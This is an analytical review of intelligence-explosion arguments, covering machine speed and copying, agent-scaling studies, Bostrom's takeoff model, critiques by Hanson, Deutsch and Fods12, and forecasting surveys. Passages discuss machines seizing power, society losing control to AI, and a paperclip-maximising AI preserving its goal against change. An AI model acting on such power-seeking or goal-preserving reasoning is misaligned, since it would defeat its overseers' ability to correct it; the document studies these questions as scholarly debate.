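In his debate volume with Hanson, Yudkowsky describes minds that run a million times faster than ours, which could live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. This assumes that their thinking doesn't have to wait for the outside world. If half of research time is spent waiting, these minds would do research only about twice as fast as we do.

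Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that an AI at 1,000H might fit the next thousand years of science into one year, assuming that the speed of experiments doesn't significantly limit progress. But if anything other than thinking took up even 0.1% of research time, which is less than nine hours a year, thinking a thousand times faster would make research only 500 times faster.

Researchers can partly measure these shares. *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which AI coding agents improve the control programs of physical robots, records the fraction of research time that the robots and the graphics processors are each in use. None of the leading coding agents kept either fully busy. If a robot were running experiments 40% of the time, instant thinking could make the research at most 2.5 times faster with the same robot and the same experiments. Adding more agents, each with its own robot, greatly reduced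 the time needed to find a successful program, but copying the software without adding robots would not have been enough.

The worked example treats the number of experiments as fixed, which is a weakness. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that cleverer researchers would find quicker ways to get the same information, perhaps through tiny experiments that avoid waiting for a whole crystal to grow. They note that companies complain that research staff are expensive and scarce, not that nature is too slow. If twice as many scientists would find faster experimental methods, today's experiments can't already be as fast as physics allows.

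This point is fair and raises the limit in the example. Suppose the AI thinks a hundred times faster, does ten times as much thinking per project, and therefore needs only half as many experiments. The project takes 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 of the original time, so research goes 3.3 times faster instead of just under 2. But the argument doesn't show how much experimental work extra thinking can replace. It may replace a lot when a researcher is choosing between a few well-understood designs, but not when someone is measuring how a new material ages.

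### What a larger working memory would add

Greater speed alone would give the AI only the ideas a human researcher would eventually have. A larger working memory might give it different ideas, because some discoveries depend on noticing that two or three facts are related.

Suppose a field has 1,000 relevant findings, and a researcher can compare only a few of them at a time. At one minute each, checking all 499,500 pairs would take about four working years, and checking all of the roughly 166 million groups of three would take over 1,300. A mind that could hold all 1,000 findings at once might notice an important combination without checking the groups one by one.

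Notes and computers partly make up for a small working memory. A person with plenty of paper can still carry out a very long calculation, only more slowly, so part of the benefit of a larger memory is speed. The rest is harder to replace, because a researcher who has written down all the findings still has to think of looking at the right ones together. In principle, a fast enough reasoner could check every combination, so enough speed could substitute for better reasoning.

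Increasing working memory might be difficult. Loosemore and Goertzel warn that if everything in working memory has to connect with everything else, the required bandwidth could rise steeply. Ten times the memory would need about a hundred times the links, because each pair of items needs its own. They accept that this could limit a machine's depth of thought, but again point out that its clock speed could still rise.

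Different conclusions therefore require different advantages. Faster thinking is enough to speed up research, though time spent waiting limits the gain, and copies can increase the amount of research. But a machine needs better reasoning, or so much more memory that the difference hardly matters, to make discoveries no human community would ever make or to surpass human intelligence as far as humans surpass mice.

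### Experiments with more agents and longer thinking

AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions such as running code or searching the web. They offer a partial test of combining human-level ability with machine speed, memory and copying, because researchers can keep the model the same and change how long it works or how many copies work together.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, using the same tools, prompts and computing power for each. It tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks and three families of models. On a financial reasoning task that splits easily into parts, the best multi-agent arrangement did 80.8% better than the single agent. On a planning task whose steps have to happen in order, the worst arrangement did 70% worse. Coordination also helped less when the single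 agent was already good at the task. This is a problem for arguments that rely on copying an excellent researcher, because excellent researchers may gain the least from a team of copies.

Copies may also share one another's blind spots. A reader of the Muehlhauser and Salamon draft suggested that a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. A standard formula shows how serious this can be. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, the average of N agents' estimates is as reliable as the average of

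N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, ten agents are worth about five independent ones, a thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of agents is worth more than 10. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides a way to find out whether real teams face such a ceiling. It uses a small trial to estimate two parameters, one of which, β, shows whether additional agents keep adding independent evidence. A value near zero means a hard ceiling.

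*AIRA_2* (2026) studies AI research agents and models their score P, out of 100, when N subagents work for a time t:

P = 100g / (g + 1), where g = α log(γt + 1) log(βN + 1).

The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. The score rises slowly with more subagents. If β were 1 and ten subagents scored 50, a hundred would score about 66 and a thousand about 74. However, *AIRA_2* uses a formula that assumes diminishing returns, so its success in predicting scores shows only that the data are compatible with them. The score also has to level off eventually because it cannot exceed 100.

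Another option is to let one agent think for longer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model to run an organisation of agents, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists and writes their roles. According to *s³* (2026), a concurrent study of agent teams, a single agent that thinks for longer recovers about three fifths of the gain using the same number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The remaining two fifths may not all come from teamwork, because *Avalon-M1* didn't train a single-agent model on the same tasks. *Avalon-M1* also found that as the number of agents increased, their code output grew less than proportionally and their public communication grew more.

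A single agent can also benefit from doing several things at once. In *W&D* (2026), research agents performed better and needed fewer turns to find the correct answer when they could make several tool calls in one step, such as several web searches. This held for all the models tested.

The largest runs show that copying on a huge scale is already practical. OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with groups of agents that could message one another. *Avalon-M1* reports that the group that found the proof had around ten thousand agents working at once. Human researchers decided which version of the problem each group received and passed insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents.

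### Experiments with longer records

A language model's context, the text it can take into account at once, is the closest thing it has to working memory. There is less evidence that more context is better. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested agents on four open-ended tasks, letting them build up a long record of their earlier attempts. Four parallel agents did better than one on three of the tasks. Their average best score was 21% higher on AHC014, a programming contest problem. They did no better than one agent on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research, which involves improving the training of a small language model.

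Progress slowed on most tasks as the record grew. In the second half of the budget, the parallel agents' score on AHC014 rose by only 1.2%. They may already have found the easy improvements. But on another task, Frontier-CS Q171, a team of agents that periodically cleared its record finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. Clearing the record can't explain most of that lead, because the team's members could also communicate, and at equal spending the team was already 13% ahead before it had cleared anything.

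These results suggest that a longer record can sometimes hinder performance. They don't show that working memory is unimportant, because a system can store more text without using all of it well. An argument that gives machines a vast working memory depends on their being able to use all the stored text well, but a large context only guarantees that they can store it.

### Hanson's betterness objection

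Robin Hanson's blog post *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies the idea of an intelligence explosion. Suppose someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory. Soon this person can make everything in the world much better. Nobody expects this to happen, because what makes a car better has little to do with what makes a friendship better.

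Hanson thinks "intelligence" is almost as broad as "betterness". In his debate volume with Yudkowsky, he says it covers basically all mental tasks, and argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Muehlhauser's web page of objections and replies, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, quotes Hanson's view that "very general and useful theories are quite rare".

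The parody is most effective against people who expect a single insight to improve every mental ability, and less so against the package of machine attributes, since a faster chip speeds up nearly every kind of thinking without any general theory. Muehlhauser similarly replies that an explosion doesn't need a breakthrough that improves everything at once, because an AI could use its speed, copies and coordination to improve itself in dozens or thousands of separate ways. This is a good answer to the charge that the idea is incoherent, but each improvement has its own difficulties, and a general increase in speed doesn't show that any of them will lead to better reasoning.

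Yudkowsky also disputes that mental abilities are so varied. In the debate, he points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He thinks the mind has a few major systems that work together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones. Hanson answers that the correlation could have other causes, such as a general feature of brain chemistry, and he sees little reason to think people with high IQs have a different brain architecture.

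Yudkowsky's 2013 report offers a way to make progress without first agreeing on a definition. The key question, he argues, is how large the returns are when a system reinvests its cognitive abilities in improving those abilities. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes:

- If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Returns are so poor that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one.
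- If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a small fraction.
- If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

The time each cycle takes matters as well as the return. In the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes, because some of the neutrons arrived after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve itself by editing its software would have much shorter cycles than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

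This improves on arguing about the word, because an author has to say what the system invests and what it gets back. Measurement is still a problem, though. Neutrons are easy to count, but the size of the returns on cognitive ability depends on the choice of scale, as it does with chess ratings.

Yudkowsky would not want a definition to decide the matter. He criticises definitions that make self-improvement impossible or very slow, because a machine that fails to meet them might still invent powerful technologies. Definitions that make an explosion look easy, such as one that counts every increase in speed as an increase in intelligence, should not decide the matter either.

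### Deutsch's view that machines add nothing new in kind

The physicist David Deutsch raises a different objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. In his view, machines could think in the same way faster and with more working memory, but no mind could understand things that people never could. Deutsch therefore sees no reason to single out AI as a technology that changes everything, and *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that "we already have billions of humans".

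If Deutsch is right, no machine could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, because mice aren't explainers at all. That is compatible with the argument from speed, memory and copying, which doesn't require a new kind of mind, and he accepts that machines could have the first two advantages. People may also be able to understand something in principle but take a very long time to do it. For example, a researcher checking every group of three findings would need more than a thousand years to finish.

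Muehlhauser replies that speed, copying and coordination would be transformative even without other advantages. The billions of people alive today are also a poor comparison for copies of an expert, because most of them are not AI researchers and training another one takes decades. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that a machine expert could become an "instant community" of collaborators as soon as it was copied. The copies' correlated errors may limit what such a community adds, but that is a different objection from Deutsch's.

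### Defending the package part by part

Defenders have a good reply to the charge that they add extra abilities to "human-level AI" without saying so. Nobody is planning to build a machine with human reasoning, human memory and a human pace of work. AI systems run on computers, so a forecast that leaves out the advantages of computers describes something that will never exist. Forecasts of what AI will do should therefore consider human-level reasoning and those advantages together.

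In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson agrees that the source of a machine's abilities may not matter much, but he draws a different lesson. He argues that Muehlhauser and Salamon's worries depend on our descendants having greater capacities and different values from ours, whether those capacities come from intelligence or raw physical power. This is persuasive for conflicts of power, since a society could lose control to machines that are only faster and more numerous. It doesn't help with Good's argument, which requires a machine's advantage to help it design a better machine.

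The reply also requires a separate argument for each part of the package. The argument is strongest for copying, because companies already run thousands of agents at once, though the number of copies depends on hardware. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that an AGI that needed a world-class supercomputer would be hard to copy on a large scale, and that this would slow the early stages of an explosion. The argument for a large and usable working memory is much weaker.

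Longer thinking, larger contexts and additional copies also draw on the same supply of computing power. A company with enough to run a thousand copies at normal speed can't give each copy a hundred times as much thinking per day without more or better hardware. An argument that assumes the greatest plausible speed, the largest memory and the most copies may therefore count the same chips several times.

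Machine speed, memory and copying also don't explain why one AI project would get far ahead of the others. Hanson notes in the debate volume that every competing team has the advantages of silicon and editable code. These could make AI research as a whole much faster, but for one project to take over the world by itself, it would need a further advantage, such as a powerful idea that its rivals lacked.

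## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the shifting sense of "intelligence"

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the intelligence explosion argument to a wide audience. Bostrom accepts that a machine could be superintelligent by thinking faster than humans, by combining many minds, or by reasoning better. Critics object that the book also moves between several meanings of "intelligence", and that no single meaning makes every step of its argument plausible.

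### The definition and the human baseline

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. He leaves open how the machine works and whether it is conscious.

Bostrom's point of comparison for superintelligence has varied. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. He kept that comparison in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his 2014 book, and separated "qualitative" advantages from speed and memory. The book's definition mentions only "humans". If that means typical people, the standard is much lower. Every AI researcher is far better than the typical person at designing AI systems, so a machine could be too and still be unable to improve on its designers' work.

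*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), written after the book, discusses machines that could substitute for almost all human labour. Machines might meet that standard through speed and numbers, even if none reasoned better than a person.

In the book, takeoff starts at the human baseline, the level of one individual. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, lists the later milestones in Bostrom's model. The first is crossover, when the system contributes most of the work of improving itself. Then a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and later reaches "strong superintelligence". Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

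The human baseline and crossover can be far apart. If a project employs a thousand researchers, one system that works as well as a researcher adds only 0.1% to the project's effort. The project would need more than a thousand such systems before machines did most of the work. The reading group's notes give a similar example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so they work only 1.0005 times as fast on the next improvement.

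### What each form of superintelligence could do alone

Bostrom's three forms are:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind.

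Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence compares the machine with a typical person, while his definition of collective superintelligence compares it with the best existing system, which might be a large research organisation. A typical mind running a thousand times faster would therefore count as a speed superintelligence but might be much less capable than a collective one.

Speed alone would support the claim that machines will do human-level thinking much faster. It wouldn't guarantee progress in AI design, because a typical person who thinks for a thousand years may still be a poor AI researcher. The argument for takeoff depends on speeding up someone already good at AI research.

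A collective superintelligence is best at tasks that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. It suggests that a fast individual could do anything a comparable group could, except perhaps where the group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches.

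People disagree about how much adding scientists speeds up research. One reader of those notes estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, which would mean total output hardly changed. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and found each publishable experiment far harder than the last. The same reader doubted that science would keep its present pace if the profession shrank to its size in the 1700s. If the easy discoveries are gone, a larger research community may still be worth having, but its size is a poor predictor of how fast it will progress.

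Quality superintelligence is the form that would let machines discover things people in practice never could. But it doesn't have to be better than people at the things people already do, so its special abilities might not include designing machines. Even if they did, a single expensive system that thought at a human pace could take years to build its successor.

Bostrom distinguishes between the direct and indirect reach of the three forms. Each form is directly suited to different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. This is plausible if people could build a quality superintelligence given enough time, because fast or numerous machines of human ability could then build one too. But the argument leaves open whether that step would take a week or a century, so a forecast of fast takeoff needs evidence about how long it takes to get from one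 form to another.

### The rate equation

Bostrom models takeoff with an equation:

dI/dt = O / R.

In the equation, I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that people and machines put into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (the effort required for each extra unit of intelligence). The equation is true by definition, so any forecast has to come from further claims about O and R.

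Bostrom expects optimization power (O) to rise because human-level AI would attract investment and because, after crossover, the system would contribute more to its own improvement as it became more intelligent. He also thinks recalcitrance (R) may be low, since the last obstacle might be a single missing insight, a machine could learn a great deal by reading the internet, and a project could buy much more hardware. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

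In its notes, the reading group makes a good objection to the claim about R. Reading the internet and buying hardware are one-off gains that developers would probably have used already on the way to human-level AI. Language models are evidence for this objection, since they learned from much of the internet long before they could do useful research. The group also identifies a gap in the claim about O. Extra investment increases the effort behind many projects, but it rarely makes one of them productive enough to supply most of its own inputs.

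Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works out what happens after crossover. He assumes that intelligence is a type of optimization power, so that O is proportional to I. Everything then depends on how R changes as the system becomes more intelligent. Suppose that intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10% a year:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Time to reach 100 |
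|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as I rises | dI/dt = 0.1 I² | 9.9 years, and infinite after 10 |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = 0.1 I | 46 years |
| Rises with the square root of I | dI/dt = 0.1 √I | 180 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 0.1 | 990 years |

In all four cases, the system contributes more to its own improvement as it becomes more intelligent, but only the first produces anything like an explosion within a decade. Bostrom gives the steady improvement of computer chips as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. Hoffman replies that the industry also put more and more resources into improving them, so the example doesn't clearly show that each improvement became easier.

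In Hoffman's version, *I* is both the quantity that grows and the ability to make that quantity grow. Treating the two as one comes close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but the assumption is easier to overlook when one letter stands for both.

Like growth in chess ability, R also depends on the choice of scale. If R is constant on one measure of intelligence, then on the logarithm of that measure it rises as intelligence increases. Asking whether AI research has low recalcitrance therefore makes little sense until someone has chosen a scale.

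Bostrom's argument also depends on the form of superintelligence. His clearest reason to expect low recalcitrance is that a project can buy more hardware, which mainly makes a system faster or allows more copies of it. This is weak evidence that the quality of the system's reasoning will be easy to improve, since that may require insights a project can't buy.

### Three senses of "intelligence"

The best-known criticism of the book's vocabulary appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Fods12 (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, finds three senses of "intelligence" in the book:

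- Range is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do.
- Quantity is general mental effectiveness, measured by a single number.
- Planning is skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal.

Fods12 then asks how likely four outcomes would be under each sense of intelligence. Fods12 considers the first, a quick takeoff, highly unlikely if intelligence means range, likely if it means quantity, and unclear if it means planning. The second outcome is that the machine acquires all six of what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Fods12 considers this highly likely if intelligence means range and highly unlikely in the other two senses.

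The last two outcomes are that the machine has an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, and that it keeps its goals unchanged. If intelligence means range, Fods12 thinks the first is highly unlikely and the second unlikely. Fods12 considers both likely if intelligence means planning, and unclear if it means quantity. Since no single sense makes all four outcomes likely, Fods12 concludes that the equivocation makes Bostrom's argument fail, but admits that the individual judgments are vague and subjective.

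Of the four outcomes, a takeoff requires only that machines can improve intelligence, and perhaps that they can do technological research. Hacking and manipulation matter mainly for whether a machine could seize power. The conflict relevant to takeoff is between range and quantity.

Fods12 presents this conflict as a dilemma. Bostrom treats intelligence as a range of abilities when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at improving AI because this is a cognitive task, but as a quantity when he argues that intelligence would grow exponentially. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there is no single variable to put into the rate equation. But if it is a single number, a machine could score highly and still be useless at building AI, just as a person can score very well on an IQ test without knowing how to program.

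The second half of this dilemma undermines one of Fods12's verdicts, because if a machine can score highly and still be useless at building AI, a high score doesn't make a quick takeoff likely. The table of growth rates gives another reason to doubt a quick takeoff, since even a single quantity that feeds back into itself can take centuries to grow a hundredfold.

### Could several abilities improve together?

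The verdict that takeoff is highly unlikely in the sense of range is also too strong. A commenter on Fods12's post replied that several abilities could reinforce one another, as they may have done in human evolution. Let x be a system's skill at writing code and y its judgement about which experiments to run. Suppose that each ability helps to improve the other:

dx/dt = 0.2y and dy/dt = 0.2x.

If both abilities start at 1, they grow exponentially and reach 100 after about 23 years. The model includes no general intelligence, and neither ability directly improves itself. An ability can still be part of a feedback loop if it helps improve a second ability that helps improve the first. This is relevant to Fods12's objection, made to another commenter, that skill at chess may not help anyone design a better chess program.

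The commenter said that growth would run away if all the system's eigenvalues, the growth rates of its independent patterns of change, were positive. This condition is stricter than necessary. A single positive eigenvalue can be enough, as in this example, where the eigenvalues are 0.2 and −0.2.

Hoffman's own model also has two growing quantities, software and hardware. An AI can use its intelligence to write better software or to earn money for more hardware. Suppose intelligence is the square root of the product of software and hardware. Growth is then exponential if both improve, but slower than exponential if only software improves, because returns diminish.

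The same reasoning shows how a takeoff could stall. If the system can't improve its judgement about experiments, y stays at 1 and coding skill rises by only 0.2 a year, so it takes 495 years to reach 100 instead of 23. Fods12 made a similar point in reply to the commenter, adding that abilities might also inhibit one another and that the interactions between dozens of them would be very complex. Even ten abilities have 90 possible effects on one another. The takeoff argument can work without a single quantity, but it then requires evidence that the important abilities improve each other and that none of them stops improving.

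Fods12 doubted that a few general factors would improve many abilities at once, because progress in AI had come largely from methods tailored to particular tasks. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2018. General-purpose language models have since weakened the argument, because the same model can now write software, do mathematics and translate, and newer models have improved at all three. But abilities that improve together don't necessarily cause one another to improve, since more data, better training methods and more computing power could account for the progress in all of them.

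Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, compares levels of intelligence without using a single score. He treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and a system becomes more intelligent if it improves in at least one of them and gets no worse in any other. This definition can describe a chain of successors in which each is better than the last, but it can't rank successors with different strengths or support a claim of exponential growth.

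"Unclear" is a fairer verdict for both range and quantity, given the evidence in the book. Bostrom needs to say which abilities feed back into AI design. Fods12 is right that the book's simple equation makes this look easier than it is, but wrong to conclude that a mixture of abilities can't take off.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon base their charge of equivocation against the argument for existential risk partly on Bostrom's wording. They think the premise about losing control, which they call the singularity claim, requires general intelligence because Bostrom defines superintelligence as something like human intelligence, only more of it.

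Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Bostrom says explicitly that by "intelligence" he means roughly instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out how to achieve whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon argue that neither the general nor the instrumental sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true. In their view, an agent with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. They doubt that an agent with only instrumental intelligence could threaten everyone.

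Part of this second doubt concerns takeoff. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person, has no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask how such a system could step outside its task and consider, for example, getting more computing power. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. Skill within a fixed task isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, since a machine has to treat its own design, or a successor's, as something it can improve. But people could give it that task, as AI companies already do when they use AI to help build new models.

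Their other doubt, about whether a machine would reflect on its goals, has little to do with how quickly machines could improve. A machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of helping people could both be excellent AI researchers. Goals would affect takeoff mainly if they kept a machine from building a successor.

### The separate dispute about goals

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare them, and its present standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It would switch only in unusual cases, such as if a more powerful AI promised it an enormous heap of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy every paperclip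 otherwise.

Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that plays Go could work out that killing everyone would help it win, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it could consider both thoughts. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, the second thought is false, and a more intelligent machine should be better at rejecting falsehoods. If "bad" means something else, such as causing suffering, the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

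Häggström admits that this reply depends on a view about ethics. It would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he concedes that his argument for stable goals is slightly circular because it assumes they don't. The possibility that they do hold lowers his estimate of the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

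Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even these conditions might not help. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. Dung reads this as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. On this reading, a machine could write excellent papers on ethics and then kill everyone to make paperclips, and these philosophers would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

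Dung's reply also answers Fods12, who finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine able to ponder moral dilemmas and interpret poetry would keep pursuing paperclips. Being able to question a goal is different from wanting to change it. Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for certain results. Systems trained this way can become very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one such as the score for driving in circles in a video game. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether this would still hold for a system that could handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks.

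## "Human level" as a point, a range and a survey question

Bostrom starts takeoff at the level of one individual, but individuals differ. If the weakest and strongest human thinkers are close together on the scale of possible minds, the choice of individual hardly matters. If they are far apart, AI could take decades to pass from one to the other, and "human-level AI" could refer to any point along the way.

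### The narrow-band argument

According to one popular argument, the human range is narrow because the least and most able people have brains of almost identical design, so they must lie close together in the much larger space of possible minds. On this view, an AI that improves steadily should cross the whole range almost at once.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* retells Yudkowsky's version. A forecaster might naively expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, so for all we know AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

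Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting research project AI Impacts, thinks this reasoning is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she points out that the cleverest people may just have better copies of the same brain design, rather than a better design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move. Someone may be able to fix a slow car with a broken fuel tank in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already done. An inventor whose own first car has just reached two miles per hour has no such design to repair, and might need two centuries to match the fast cars in the yard.

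Genetics could explain why people differ so much in ability. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them, and the balance between the two could produce a wide spread regardless of how hard it is to improve on the best brains. AI developers would then learn very little from the spread about how hard their own task is.

A reader of Grace's post suggested that computers, too, might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace answered that the leading AI system is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that a well-funded project would be unlikely to have a good design but only broken copies of it. This answer is less convincing for systems that developers can make much better by running the same design with more computing power.

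The argument also depends on the choice of scale. Alexander considers the encephalization quotient, a rough measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). If humans are far beyond other animals, people can differ widely from one another and still all be cleverer than chimpanzees.

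### How long machines have taken to cross the range

Grace's objections remove a reason to expect a fast crossing, but they don't show that the crossing will be slow. The history of games is more direct evidence. According to Alexander's account of Grace's research, chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

Go is a mixed case, because programs took 19 years to go from beating a child to beating a world champion, but covered the professional part of that range in about six months. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

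One of Alexander's readers suggested that these times depend more on the method than on the width of the human range. Early chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady increase in depth. AlphaGo saved an enormous amount of work by ignoring hopeless moves. If the reader is right, a change of method can turn a slow crossing of the human range into a fast one, and the chess record is a poor guide to future progress.

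Several recent crossings have been fast:

- In late 2023, AI researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected these forecasts. Within about three years, OpenAI's agents had resolved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes.
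- In 2023, AI systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a person seconds. By September 2026 they were completing tasks that take human experts hours to days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).
- Claude models that Anthropic released in 2025 made better AI research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time. In April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports.

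The mathematics case is the most impressive, because AI did better on a famous problem than any living mathematician had, and did so before most researchers expected it to produce a publishable theorem. On research decisions, the model was only modestly better than the researchers it was compared with. It won 64% of the time, which in chess corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

AI can also be far above people at one task and below them at another. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI could therefore cross the human range quickly in each ability but slowly overall, if it crosses at different times in different abilities. The time between the first and last crossings may matter more for takeoff than the distance between an average person and Einstein.

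### Where the clock starts

Forecasters can agree about the whole course of AI progress and still disagree about how fast takeoff will be, because they measure it from different starting levels. They also choose different endpoints, and Chalmers, for example, uses a different target from Loosemore and Goertzel. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years.

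Suppose, using invented numbers, that an average adult scores 1, the best expert 4 and the whole AI research community 100, and that takeoff ends at 1,000. In the middle column of the table, AI's score doubles every two years throughout. In the last column, the doubling time falls to three months once AI matches the research community, because AI can then do all the work of improving itself.

| "Human level" means | Takeoff at a constant pace | Takeoff if progress speeds up |
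|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 20 years | 14 years |
| The best expert | 16 years | 10 years |
| The research community | 6.6 years | 10 months |

Each column describes a single history, so the rows differ only in what the forecaster calls human-level. A higher standard makes human-level AI arrive later and the takeoff after it look faster. Combining an early date for AI that matches an average adult with the 10-month takeoff measured from AI that matches a research community is a mistake.

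If the narrow-band argument worked, it would bring the first two rows together. It would not affect the third, because the argument compares individual brains and the third row concerns a research community.

Some researchers believe AI is already partway across the human range. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% thought AI can already do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, but only about 6% thought AI already exists that considerably exceeds the best experts. The sample is small, but most of those who think AI has reached the human level evidently don't think it has far surpassed it.

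### Every task or every occupation

In each of its four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, AI Impacts has used two descriptions of machines that outperform people at everything.

High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

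Both standards are high because a machine has to beat the people who do each job, including AI researchers. Both also include cost, so a machine that reasoned as well as a person but cost more to run would not qualify.

An occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates ought to be close together, but they are decades apart:

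| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

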